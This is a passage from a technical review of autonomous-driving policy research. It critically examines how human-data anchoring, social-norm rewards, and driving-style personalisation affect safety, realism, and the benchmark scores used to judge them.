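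The paper plots this gap against the number of training scenes, not hours of human driving. More scenes give the policy more roads and starting positions to practise on, even when the anchor stays the same. With 10 scenes, the anchored and unanchored policies both had at-fault collision rates of about 14% in replay. With 50,000 scenes, the rate fell to 0.7% for the policy with a 30-minute anchor. For the unanchored policy at 50,000 scenes, the paper gives two figures, 2.1% in the main results and 0.5% to 1% in an appendix. The higher figure is more plausible, because a policy with a replay rate of 1% or less could not have a gap of 1.5 points.

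Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions in the table above leaves those attributed to other vehicles, which occur in 0.6% of trips without an anchor, 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor and 0.6% with the 30-hour anchor. If a car slows down where the recorded driver did not, a recorded vehicle can hit it from behind, and the at-fault rule does not count that collision against the car. This is fair when the car has good reason to brake, but the rule also excludes collisions that follow needless braking.

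Recorded vehicles can't react to the car under test, which can distort the result. The web page for *SPACeR*, a related self-play method, gives an example in which a car changes lanes, the recorded vehicle behind it carries on, and the two collide. When a SPACeR policy drives the vehicle behind, that vehicle slows down and the two don't collide. The score of the car under test rises from 0.38 to 0.70, although its policy is the same. Replay therefore can't show whether people would accommodate a car's behaviour.

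A policy can also become good at avoiding vehicles that never react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against recordings, and these had the lowest at-fault collision rates in replay, 0.2% to 0.3%. When the policies drove among copies of themselves, their rates rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A low collision rate in replay may therefore reflect practice against replay, and by itself it is weak evidence of compatibility with people.

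Holding self-play close to human data gives a smaller advantage when the other cars react. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies among cars driven by the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, in the 200 scenes where the policy-controlled car's path crossed the most other paths.

| Policy, 200 hard scenes | At-fault collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic | Successful trips, replay | Successful trips, rule-based traffic |
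|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

The 30-minute anchor cuts at-fault collisions by 2.3 points in replay. Among rule-based cars, it cuts them by 1.0 point and has no effect on successful trips. Rule-based cars are also a poor substitute for human drivers, but the comparison suggests that some of the benefit in replay comes from coping with traffic that does not give way.

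None of the scenes tests long waits, because the recorded driver reached the goal within nine seconds in each one. A policy that freezes at a busy junction for half a minute could therefore still do well in these tests. By comparison, Koev's car had 20 seconds to cross its junction and often failed to go.

### A stronger anchor and a second reward

An anchor built from more data could in principle guide the policy better than one built from half an hour of data. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The model is a version of SMART trained further in closed-loop simulation with a procedure called CAT-K. It takes every road user in the scene as input, while the policy it guides receives only what is within 50 metres. The policy is about 50 times smaller than the reference model and runs roughly ten times faster, which matters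 because Chang and colleagues want it to drive the surrounding traffic when engineers test other planners.

The reference model enters the training in two places. The reward at each step is

reward = task reward + α × log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that the reference model gives to the action the policy took. The task reward pays for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A KL penalty with its own weight, β, then compares the two sets of probabilities, using the second order in the junction example, KL(policy ‖ anchor).

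The two terms reward different behaviour, though they look similar. At the invented junction, a car that always stops earns an average of log 0.6, or −0.51, from the likelihood reward. A car that exactly matches the human mixture earns −0.90, because it sometimes takes the less common actions. The likelihood reward alone is therefore higher for permanent stopping than for driving like people. The KL penalty adds a bonus for variety, which makes the human mixture the best choice.

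Chang and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they trained with each term separately. They measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that scores simulated driving between 0 and 1 by how closely its speeds, accelerations, distances and road positions match recorded ones. Adding only the likelihood reward to the task reward changed realism from 0.70 to 0.69 and made the policy's actions less varied. Adding only the KL penalty raised realism to 0.73. When they kept the penalty but removed the reward for reaching the goal, realism rose slightly to 0.74. The reference model had learned from people driving to destinations, so staying close to it was enough to keep the car moving.

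| Policy | Realism | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| SMART, imitation only | 0.720 | 17% | 13% |
| CAT-K, imitation only | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |

SPACeR drives more realistically than ordinary self-play and collides about as often. The project's web page gives different results, in which ordinary self-play collides in 1% of cases and SPACeR in 2%. Neither set of results shows a large effect on safety, and it is unclear from the two together whether SPACeR is slightly safer or slightly less safe.

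The quality of the reference model mattered surprisingly little. With the weakest of six reference models, which had a realism score of 0.636, the trained policy still reached 0.732. Self-play corrected many of the reference model's faults, as in the experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues. A moderate KL penalty seems to narrow the choice among competent ways of driving more than it forces the policy to copy the reference model.

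### Boston habits in Singapore

The drop in arrivals that comes with greater realism depends on the weight of the penalty and the length of training. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) explored both in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using a method they call NOMAD. They trained an imitation policy on recordings from Boston, then adapted it to Singapore through a billion steps of self-play on Singapore's map. The Boston policy was both the starting point and the anchor. They used recordings from Singapore only to measure realism, on the same benchmark as Chang and colleagues.

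Increasing the KL weight made the adapted policies more realistic but less likely to reach their destinations. Wang and colleagues judged 0.08 to be the best balance and used it for every pair of cities. They show results for the other weights only in a chart, without exact numbers for how much a given increase lowers the arrival rate.

The frontier they report numerically comes from policies saved at different points in training, all at a weight of 0.08. Realism ranges from 0.757 to 0.770 and success from 87.3% to 94.3%. The table shows results for some of these policies, averaged over five training runs, from a later test that gave slightly different values.

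| Policy tested in Singapore | Realism | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation policy, not adapted | 0.680 | 42.3% |
| Imitation policy trained on Singapore recordings | 0.701 | 55.5% |
| NOMAD, most realistic | 0.771 | 87.3% |
| NOMAD | 0.768 | 89.7% |
| NOMAD | 0.766 | 91.0% |
| NOMAD | 0.765 | 92.6% |
| NOMAD | 0.763 | 93.3% |
| NOMAD, most successful | 0.758 | 94.3% |
| Self-play from scratch, no human data | about 0.65 to 0.70 | about 99% |

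Along NOMAD's frontier, success rises by seven points while realism falls by only about 0.013. Neighbouring rows differ by little more than the variation between training runs. Self-play without human data gains about five more points of success but loses at least 0.05 in realism, a much steeper trade-off. Both imitation policies are worse than every NOMAD policy on both measures, so their low success is not evidence that human-like policies must reach their destinations less often.

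Part of the conflict is not visible in the realism score, because the score includes collisions and departures from the road. A policy that learns to stay on Singapore's roads scores as more human even if it accelerates unnaturally. As NOMAD became more successful during training, its road-position component rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, but the car's motion became less human-like, with the speed and acceleration component falling from about 0.51 to 0.42.

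The success rate can include trips with collisions, because it counts any car that reaches its goal in time and the simulator lets cars continue after a collision. However, few of NOMAD's failures come from collisions. In one breakdown, the adapted policy failed in 7.7% of trips, mostly by running out of time without hitting anything or leaving the road (6.5% of trips). The unadapted policy failed mostly by driving off the road.

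Success also falls at larger weights for a reason specific to this experiment. People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so a heavier penalty holds the car closer to habits that are wrong for its new city. An anchor trained on Singapore recordings might allow a larger weight with less loss. Wang and colleagues trained such a policy, with the same method and further practice in the recorded scenes, and found a modest improvement over NOMAD on both measures.

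Wang and colleagues also looked for private conventions. Policies from five separate training runs drove as well with one another as with their own copies, which argues against conventions peculiar to a single run. But Wang and colleagues note, in explaining this result, that all five had the same Boston anchor. The policies could therefore share habits that people in Singapore do not. They succeeded less often in replayed Singapore traffic than among copies, but still far more often than the unadapted policy.

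### Driving like people or being considerate

None of these experiments explicitly trained the policy to value other road users' outcomes. Cornelisse and colleagues justify human-like driving by its effect on coordination. Drivers have their own destinations but also rely on shared norms and expectations, so a car that fits in with them should be easier to drive alongside. Chang and colleagues likewise want cars to be predictable and socially aware. These are good reasons to prefer a policy that drives like people do, but they don't establish that such a policy is considerate.

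A policy that imitates people also learns their bad driving. The collision penalty removes some of it, because the policy can depart from human driving where copying it would lead to a crash. But the penalty doesn't discourage manoeuvres that force someone else to brake hard without causing a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues reduce the problem by copying only the recorded driving of the Waymo car, which an expert was driving by hand. They chose these recordings partly because they are cleaner and partly because nothing guarantees the quality of the drivers around the car.

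The anchored cars look more considerate in the videos, where they keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions where the unanchored cars push through. Cornelisse and colleagues did not report how much delay or braking either kind of car causes, and they could not have measured this with replayed traffic. The penalty made the cars gentler because self-play without human data had made them more aggressive than most people. The same penalty would make a car less considerate if it had started out more patient than the drivers in its data.

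High realism does not guarantee safety either. Chang and colleagues compared five models and found that CAT-K had the highest realism but collided more often than SPACeR. They also found scenes in which sensor errors made a recorded car appear to crash or hit the kerb. In these scenes, the benchmark gives a low score to a simulated car that drives safely.

Unlike the target angle, the KL weight cannot be set to make the car more considerate than the recorded drivers. Raising it only brings the car's driving closer to theirs. A designer who wants a car more considerate than those drivers has to select more considerate recordings or add the wanted behaviour to the reward.

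## Social norms as a reward in interactions between people and automated vehicles

Recordings of human driving include encounters that went badly, and a policy trained to stay close to those recordings learns from the bad encounters as well as the good ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, instead looked for what separates good encounters from bad ones and rewarded a policy for producing it. They call the resulting principles social norms and argue that these make a policy safer and better at coordinating with people. Under these norms the car sometimes has to go first, so considerate driving does not always mean giving way.

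### A crossing game with points

In the experiment, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. They approach the same point along straight paths and can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. From the balanced starting positions, they collide if neither changes speed.

In a game run by Yang and colleagues, one player controls a car and the other controls a pedestrian at a crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The player who crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. Ninety-six people played 3,456 games against one another. The researchers paid them by final ranking, which may have made them more competitive than people at a real crossing.

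A game ends as soon as one player is across, after 6.2 seconds on average, so the score doesn't reflect whether the other player would ever have got across. If the car brakes to a standstill at the start, which takes half a second from its average starting speed, it loses about 8 points and keeps 42. A pedestrian who then walks across at a steady pace gets 100, which makes the joint score 142 out of a possible 150. Two people averaged about 83, judging by the participants' individual scores. A car that never crosses could therefore do very well on the joint score.

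### Three principles from good crossings

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by joint score and compared the groups. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the worst games without a collision, both players sped up and then both braked.

The first principle, outcome predictability, is that both players can tell early who will go first. To measure it, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to read the last second of play and estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: pedestrian first, car first, or collision. They then computed the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

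entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the three outcomes. These invented probabilities show how it behaves.

| Pedestrian first | Car first | Collision | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 bits |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.52 bits |
| 2% | 3% | 95% | 0.33 bits |

The near-certain crash has the lowest entropy of the three. Entropy measures how clear the outcome is, not how good, and a car parked at the crossing would also keep it low. It was still a useful signal in the human games, because it fell quickly in the best ones and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision. Yang and colleagues sum the entropy over a game and treat a total above 5.27 as a deadlock that someone should break.

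The second principle, value alignment, is that one player claims priority while the other yields. Yang and colleagues compute an SVO angle for each player at every moment. With pedestrian speeds doubled to make them comparable with the car's, the formula is

own reward = exp(own average speed so far) × exp(own current speed − typical speed)

other's reward = exp(other's average speed so far)

angle = arctan(other's reward / own reward).

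They take a sum of 90° for the two players' angles to mean that the players complement each other, a lower sum to mean that both push ahead, and a higher sum to mean that both hold back. The formula supports a weaker interpretation, because multiplying the tangents of the two angles cancels the average speeds, leaving only the current speeds. The sum is therefore 90° whenever one player exceeds the typical speed by as much as the other falls short of it, including when both drive at the typical speed. The table is for players with equal average speeds so far.

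| Current speeds | First player's angle | Second player's angle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player 1 above typical, the other 1 below | 20° | 70° | 90° |
| Both typical | 45° | 45° | 90° |
| Both 1 above typical | 20° | 20° | 40° |
| Both 1 below typical | 70° | 70° | 140° |

Two players heading for the same spot at typical speed get the same sum as a pair in which one has clearly given way, so a sum near 90° is compatible with complementary yielding but does not establish it.

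The third principle, advantage awareness, is that the player with the better starting position or speed should go first. Because the car's collision penalty is smaller, Yang and colleagues also use this principle to instruct the car to be more assertive and the pedestrian to be more cautious. This matches how people played, since the car went first more often even from equal starting positions. The principle is troubling as a rule for real streets because it gives priority to whoever would be hurt less in a crash.

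### Norms or a heavier collision penalty

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies in this game, one rewarded only for the task and one also rewarded for following the norms. Both started as copies of a policy trained on the human games and were then trained against a pool of fixed policies that imitated people or language models.

| At the end of training | Task-only policy | Norm-rewarded policy |
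|---|---|---|
| Estimated collision probability | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
| Sum of the two SVO angles | 75° | about 90° |
| Total entropy per game | remained high | about 2.5 |

The collision figures appear to be the outcome network's estimates, not counts of crashes. The lower two rows are weak evidence of better coordination because the norm-rewarded policy was trained on these quantities. Its reward includes a penalty for angles that move away from 90° and another for total entropy above 5.27.

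Yang and colleagues write that comparing the two policies isolates the effect of the norms. The weights in their supplement contradict this.

| Reward weight | Task-only policy | Norm-rewarded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Own progress | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Own expected score | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Switching between actions | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Joint expected score | – | 0.010 |
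| Entropy above the threshold | – | 0.010 |
| Distance of the angles from 90° | – | 0.020 |

The norm-rewarded policy has twice the collision weight and a weaker incentive to make progress. Both changes would make a policy more careful even without a reward for following norms.

The joint-score term turns out to be another collision penalty. In the formula Yang and colleagues use, every crossing without a collision is worth 150 points to the pair and every collision −250. If p is the collision probability, the joint expected score is

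150 × (1 − p) − 250 × p = 150 − 400p,

which depends on nothing but p. Advantage awareness has no separate term in the reward at all, so only the entropy and angle terms represent the norms as such.

No ablation, meaning a repeat of the training with one ingredient changed, separates these effects. A task-only policy with a collision weight of 0.030 and the other shared weights matched would show how much of the fall from 0.15 to 0.05 comes from the heavier penalty. Without this comparison, the result shows that the changes together lower estimated collision risk, but not how much the norms contribute.

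Yang and colleagues also had ten policies play one another, with 1,000 games per pair in each role. The norm-rewarded policy had the highest average individual score and the highest joint score. The task-only policy also had a fairly good individual score, but its joint score was notably lower. These results fit the claim that the norm-rewarded policy doesn't win at its partners' expense, although it had trained against opponents much like these. Neither of the two policies trained by reinforcement learning was tested with live people.

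### What live players met

The policies tested with people were based on a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which chose speeds according to written instructions. The model is too slow for a six-second game, so Yang and colleagues trained four small networks to copy its choices, one for each set of instructions. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games, 18 with each network. Yang and colleagues told them that the pairing worked as in the earlier experiment, and at the debriefing none of them appeared to have suspected otherwise.

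The scores below are approximate, calculated from the ratios Yang and colleagues report and the average of the human players.

| Instructions to the model | Policy's own score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 21 | 30 |
| Predict the opponent first | 47 | 79 |
| Fear collisions more than losing | 46 | 106 |
| Follow the three principles | 51 | 119 |
| Two people, for comparison | 41 | 83 |

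People scored 68 on average when they played the norm-informed policy, more than with any other policy and much more than when they played one another. This benefit to the human partner is the study's best evidence that the norms help coordination.

The norms matter less than the main comparison suggests, in which they gave a joint score nearly four times that of the task-only instructions. Telling the model to fear collisions raised the joint score by about 76 points, and the score with the three principles was only 13 points higher than that. The scoring rule also favours caution, since a car that stops immediately lowers the pair's score very little.

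The results of a separate test were more favorable to the norms. Yang and colleagues let five language models take over from a recorded player for two seconds, while the opponent's recording continued unchanged. Aversion to collisions made the models less likely than people to go first. With the three principles, three of the models had a lower estimated collision probability than people and were about as likely to go first. A fourth became more likely to go first without a rise in collision risk, and the fifth remained overcautious, but less so than under the other instructions.

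For DeepSeek, Yang and colleagues also tested the principles separately and in combination. Each alone lowered the estimated collision probability, and all three together lowered it most, while the chance of going first stayed the same. When copies of a policy played each other, those without advantage awareness did worse, because players with the same policy need some difference between them to decide who goes first. The scoring rule stayed constant as the written principles varied, so this comparison avoids the problem with the reward weights. But the model was also instructed to slow down when both players are aggressive, and a two-second test against a recording cannot show how a person would have responded.

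The study has no participant ratings and does not compare crossing times. It therefore supports a claim about points in a game, but does not show whether people found the policy considerate or whether the car that yielded lost much time.

### Competitive left turns in Shanghai

Real traffic offers a check on whether considerate drivers simply yield. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, filmed a junction in Shanghai during the evening rush, where drivers turning left have to cross oncoming traffic. They extracted 613 one-on-one encounters and estimated an interaction preference value (IPV) for each driver from

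utility = cos(IPV) × individual reward + sin(IPV) × group reward.

The individual reward is for making progress and staying in lane. The group reward replaces the other driver's reward in the SVO formula and grows as the two cars' closest approach becomes wider and later, which benefits both drivers. Zhao and colleagues standardise both rewards before weighting them, which addresses the arbitrary zero points and scales that made Koev's realised angle hard to interpret. A negative IPV indicates a competitive driver. To estimate a driver's IPV, they simulate drivers with many different IPVs and give more weight to those whose paths resemble the observed one.

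| Driver turning left | Average IPV | Initial time advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Went first, cooperatively | 15° | 2.77 s |
| Went first, competitively | −19° | 3.51 s |
| Yielded | 11° | −5.63 s |

Zhao and colleagues measured safety by post-encroachment time, the time between one car leaving the other's path and the other car reaching that point. It did not differ significantly between competitive and cooperative turns (p > 0.2).

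This does not show that the two kinds of turn are equally safe. Competitive drivers began with a time advantage about 0.7 seconds larger, a difference that Zhao and colleagues treat as significant although its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. They may have used up some of that extra time and finished with a similar gap. In a simulation with a 2.5-second advantage, the competitive turn ended in a collision and the cooperative one did not. With a 3.5-second advantage, neither did, but the competitive driver got a smaller gap and hardly any extra progress.

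Drivers therefore seem to gain little by competing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they do it to communicate, since pressing on makes it clear who will go first. They argue that a car that always cooperates might be socially unacceptable because it does not act as other drivers expect. The recordings show that competitive turns are common, but nobody asked the other drivers whether they approved. The competitive label also partly reflects the shape of the turn, since cooperative drivers took a straighter path.

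### When yielding is the wrong response

In one recorded encounter, an oncoming driver who could have gone first kept slowing down, and the driver turning left accelerated through the gap. Waiting would have wasted the other driver's courtesy and delayed both. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) cites video evidence of automated cars on real roads failing to proceed when someone yields to them.

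Koev's social reward would discourage the car from accepting the offer, because it favours slowing down and penalises the car when a neighbour brakes, even if the neighbour is braking to let it through. The prosocial and altruistic policies may therefore have lost some arrivals at the simulated intersection because the reward defines social behaviour as yielding. Koev's cross traffic rarely offers a gap out of courtesy, so that experiment cannot show how many arrivals were lost for this reason.

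Live drivers do make such offers. Broaddus and colleagues analysed encounters between 50 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and three kinds of automated car. The following shares combine their counts across all junction layouts.

| Automated car | Encounters in which the person went first |
|---|---|
| Never yields | 5% |
| Trained on human encounters | 58% |
| Always yields | 76% |

People let even the car that always yielded go first about a quarter of the time. They also responded differently to the three cars. At a junction where neither side had a clear right of way, drivers accelerated earlier when facing the car that always yielded.

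People may also take advantage of a vehicle that is guaranteed to stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people crossed in front of a real automated vehicle that slowed down for them only some of the time. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. The safety operator had to stop the vehicle three times, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and Soni and Fox did not test one that always yields, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how often such a car would get stuck in ordinary traffic.

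Unlike a yielding target, a target based on complementary roles would reward the car for going when someone lets it through. It would not prevent the car from freezing in a steady stream of assertive drivers, because with the other drivers moving fast and the car standing still, the angles could sum to 90° and the entropy would be low. A designer who adopts such a target still has to reward the car for reaching its own destination and test it on trips that continue after the other road user has gone.

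## Personal driving styles in end-to-end planners

A passenger in a hurry may want the car to get past a merging vehicle before it pulls out, while the driver of that vehicle would rather be let in. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) shows recordings of an aggressive driver keeping up speed past the merge point and a conservative one braking to make room. Matching the passenger's preferred style can therefore disadvantage other drivers.

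Researchers who train cars to match a driving style mostly report that driving ability does not suffer, and some report that it improves. Their scores count collisions but don't measure how much the car delays other drivers or makes them brake.

### From camera images to a chosen style

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes laser scans, into a trajectory or control commands. Most of the policies in earlier sections received the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. An end-to-end planner must infer them from sensor data, so it can also make errors unrelated to driving style, such as failing to detect a cyclist.

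Conditioning and fine-tuning can both adapt an end-to-end planner to a driving style. Conditioning supplies the style as an extra input. For example, Hao and colleagues add a style label (aggressive, normal or conservative) to four existing planners. Fine-tuning continues the planner's training on recordings of the chosen driver or style.

Designers can also use a preference reward, which scores each planned trajectory by how well it matches the desired style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) reward trajectories that lie close to recordings in that style. Training on these few recordings alone could weaken the planner's general ability, so Li and colleagues add a loss that keeps the planner's output close to what it originally produced, much as a KL penalty keeps self-play close to human data.

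### Two scores for driving ability

Bench2Drive is a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA. Its main measure is the driving score, which Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, write as

driving score = route completion × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Each p is a penalty factor below 1 for one type of infraction, and n is the number of times that infraction occurred. If a collision has a factor of 0.6, a car that finishes its route with two collisions scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, while a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50. A car that never moves scores zero. The test is closed-loop and other vehicles can react to the ego vehicle, but CARLA also scripts some hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

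NAVSIM uses recorded scenes from real roads and scores a planned trajectory over about four seconds. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The score, called PDMS (predictive driver model score), is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress relative to a rule-based planner, and TTC whether the car stays clear of imminent collisions. C measures comfort, based on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Each ranges from 0 to 1. A car that stands still when it should drive scores zero for progress but can get full marks on everything else, for a PDMS of 7/12, or 0.58. PDMS therefore penalises a frozen car less than the driving score does, and four seconds is too short to show whether a waiting car ever sets off.

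### Fine-tuning on one person's driving

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Person2Drive, a benchmark built from 55 hours of simulated driving by 50 people using a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove the same four one-kilometre routes several times. The paper describes a driving style by the ten trajectory measurements that vary most from driver to driver.

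Dong and colleagues started with DiffusionDrive, a planner trained on Bench2Drive data, and fine-tuned only its last part, which produces the trajectory. During fine-tuning, a second network estimates the ten measurements for each planned trajectory, and the loss grows with the distance between these estimates and the measurements of the driver's own trajectory.

| | Driving score, Person2Drive | Success, Person2Drive | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Success, Bench2Drive |
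|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58.22 | 98.9% | 54.91 | 13.27% |
| After fine-tuning | 70.13 | 98.4% | 55.69 | 15.45% |

A route on Person2Drive can evidently count as a success despite infractions, because a car that finished 98.9% of its routes without any would have a driving score of at least 98.9. The car was already finishing nearly every route, so the rise of almost 12 points in its driving score probably reflects fewer or milder infractions.

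The gain may have little to do with personal style. Fine-tuning also gave the planner its first examples of people driving in Person2Drive, and any competent driver's recordings might have helped as much. Fine-tuning a planner on a mixture of other drivers' recordings would test this. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a version directly on the recordings, without the style measurements, but they compare only its style and do not report its driving score.

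The planner's style also changed very little. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, two sets of trips by the same person score 0.941 on average, and trips by different people score 0.681. Fine-tuning raised the planner's similarity to its target driver from 0.665 to 0.680, which closed about 5% of the gap to the same-person score and left the planner about as similar to that driver as a different person would be. Fifty participants still preferred the personalised version, by 76% to 24% on one route and 72% to 28% on another, so the change seems to have been noticeable. But the shift is too small to show much about how a close match would affect driving competence.

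### How a weak base model can hide a cost

The base planner succeeded on about 13% of Bench2Drive routes, whereas a published planner had reached 54.09% by October 2026. Such a low starting point makes a loss of driving competence hard to detect, because steering the planner toward a personal style can only spoil the few routes it would otherwise have completed, while extra training can improve its performance on all the others.

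In this invented example, adapting a planner to a driving style makes it fail 10% of the routes it would have completed, but the extra training involved also lets it complete 4% of the routes it would have failed.

| Success before | Lost to steering | Gained from extra training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.27% | 1.33 points | 3.47 points | 15.41% |
| 54.09% | 5.41 points | 1.84 points | 50.52% |

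The style does the same proportional harm in both rows, but the weak planner appears to improve by almost exactly the amount that Dong and colleagues report, while the stronger one loses more than three points. Their result is equally compatible with a style that did no harm. Counting the routes that changed from success to failure separately from those that changed from failure to success would distinguish the two explanations.

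A weak planner is also likely to complete mainly the easy routes, where style matters least. If it fails at every difficult merge, nobody can tell whether an aggressive style would have made those merges more dangerous.

### Asking for a style in words

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a much stronger planner, SimLingo, which takes a camera image and a written instruction. The reward combines safety, efficiency and comfort. When a passenger mentions being late for work, for example, a language model proposes a weight for each, and experts review the proposal. The policy receives the safety reward only if the time to a possible collision stays above a threshold. An aggressive instruction lowers that threshold, so a passenger who gives one is also asking for a smaller safety margin.

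For comparison, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version in which the three parts always have the same weights. The table leaves out the neutral instructions.

| Planner | Instruction | Driving score | Success | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 78.56 | 65.83% | 25.4 s |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 78.18 | 65.56% | 33.0 s |
| Fine-tuned, fixed weights | Aggressive | 82.19 | 70.97% | 19.7 s |
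| Fine-tuned, fixed weights | Conservative | 81.48 | 71.05% | 22.5 s |
| Fine-tuned, weights follow the style | Aggressive | 79.50 | 67.36% | 26.9 s |
| Fine-tuned, weights follow the style | Conservative | 82.72 | 71.56% | 47.4 s |

The personalised planner does better than SimLingo under both aggressive and conservative instructions, but fine-tuning with fixed weights had already raised success by about five points, which Wang and colleagues think came from the new safety reward. The fixed-weight version is therefore the better baseline for measuring the effect of style, although its safety and comfort thresholds still change with the instruction. Compared with that version, letting the weights follow the style lowers success by 3.6 points under aggressive instructions and raises it by 0.5 under conservative ones.

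When instructed to drive aggressively, the style-following planner has a longer travel time than the fixed-weight planner and a slightly lower average speed (7.72 against 7.86 metres per second). However, it accelerates harder and does better on Bench2Drive's separate efficiency measure.

The conservative setting more than doubles the travel time relative to fixed weights. The driving score does not reflect this increase as long as the car finishes within the time limit. Wang and colleagues end each run at the first collision, whereas the standard benchmark lets the car continue, so their scores are not directly comparable with other Bench2Drive results.

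A separate alignment score measures long-term style from driving behaviour. Drivers are first grouped by their past driving. The planner then runs with one driver's profile, and the score is the share of test routes on which its driving is classified into that driver's group. The score was 0.92 for each of two drivers whose data the planner had trained on, and 0.83 for each of two new drivers. With three routes for each of four scenario types, these scores equal 11 and 10 routes out of 12. A planner could get a perfect score by driving like a typical member of the group, without matching anything specific to the individual.

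The alignment score does not measure competence, but the accompanying driving scores suggest that fast styles slightly reduce it. Wang and colleagues give averages for ten drivers, three of whom have profiles that make the car drive faster than 8 metres per second. The average driving score is 93.2 for these three and 95.5 for the other seven. When one of the fast drivers also asked for aggressive driving in emergency-braking scenes, the score fell from 95.10 to 84.02. Another fast driver's score fell by less than one point with the same request, so the larger drop could come from a single crash.

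### Copying the styles of other planners

*Drive My Way* has a passenger's instruction to follow. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead treat six existing planners as if they were drivers with different styles. For each one, they train a small add-on that shifts a shared planner's internal description of a scene. The designer can set how much of the shift to apply:

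description used = base description + α × (styled description − base description),

where α runs from 0 (no style) to 1 (full style). Zheng and colleagues can also blend several styles without training the planner again.

The main style measure, H, averages how far peak acceleration, braking and jerk exceed those of the recorded human, in units of the variation between planners. A value of zero matches the human, and higher values mean harsher driving. The table gives results at full strength on NAVSIM. Headway is the median over scenes of the shortest time gap to a vehicle ahead.

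| Style copied | PDMS | H | NC (out of 100) | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base planner) | 0.912 | 0.47 | 98.8 | 3.76 s |
| TransFuser | 0.900 | 0.11 | 98.6 | 3.19 s |
| GTRS | 0.903 | 0.05 | 97.5 | 2.86 s |
| WoTE | 0.905 | 0.17 | 98.4 | 3.16 s |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.907 | 0.13 | 98.0 | 3.05 s |
| GoalFlow | 0.935 | 1.97 | 99.4 | 3.12 s |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.941 | 3.24 | 99.5 | 3.03 s |

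All six styles reach a PDMS of at least 0.90, but the four smooth ones score slightly below the base planner and the two harsh ones score above it. PDMS barely penalizes harsh driving here. Every style scores 100 out of 100 on its comfort component, even though copying DiffusionDriveV2 more than quadruples the car's forward jerk relative to the base planner, an increase passengers would probably notice.

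The smooth styles also have a drawback for other road users that H does not include. The copy of GTRS brakes and accelerates gently but follows other vehicles almost a second more closely than the base planner. GTRS itself keeps a gap of about 4 seconds, so the copy reproduced its smoothness but not its following distance. The collision term fell from 98.8 to 97.5, roughly doubling the points lost to collisions. Zheng and colleagues describe the collision and drivable-area terms as essentially flat. They do report closeness as a second, preliminary measure and acknowledge that all six copies shorten gaps.

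The style measure covers only trajectories that pass checks on collisions, drivable area, time to collision and progress. This gate prevents a reckless trajectory from earning credit for matching an aggressive style. But it also excludes failures from the style result, so a planner that crashed in half of all scenes could still get a perfect style score by matching its target in the other half. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the unmodified PDMS for all scenes.

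However, the planner's PDMS also depends on its selector. The planner generates 16 candidate trajectories, and the selector picks one by predicting PDMS-like quality, assuming that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. With four candidates instead of 16, the base planner's PDMS falls from 0.912 to 0.883, a larger drop than any of the styles causes. The selector may therefore discard many of the bad trajectories that a style produces. A real car could use the same safeguard, but the scores measure the style and the selector together.

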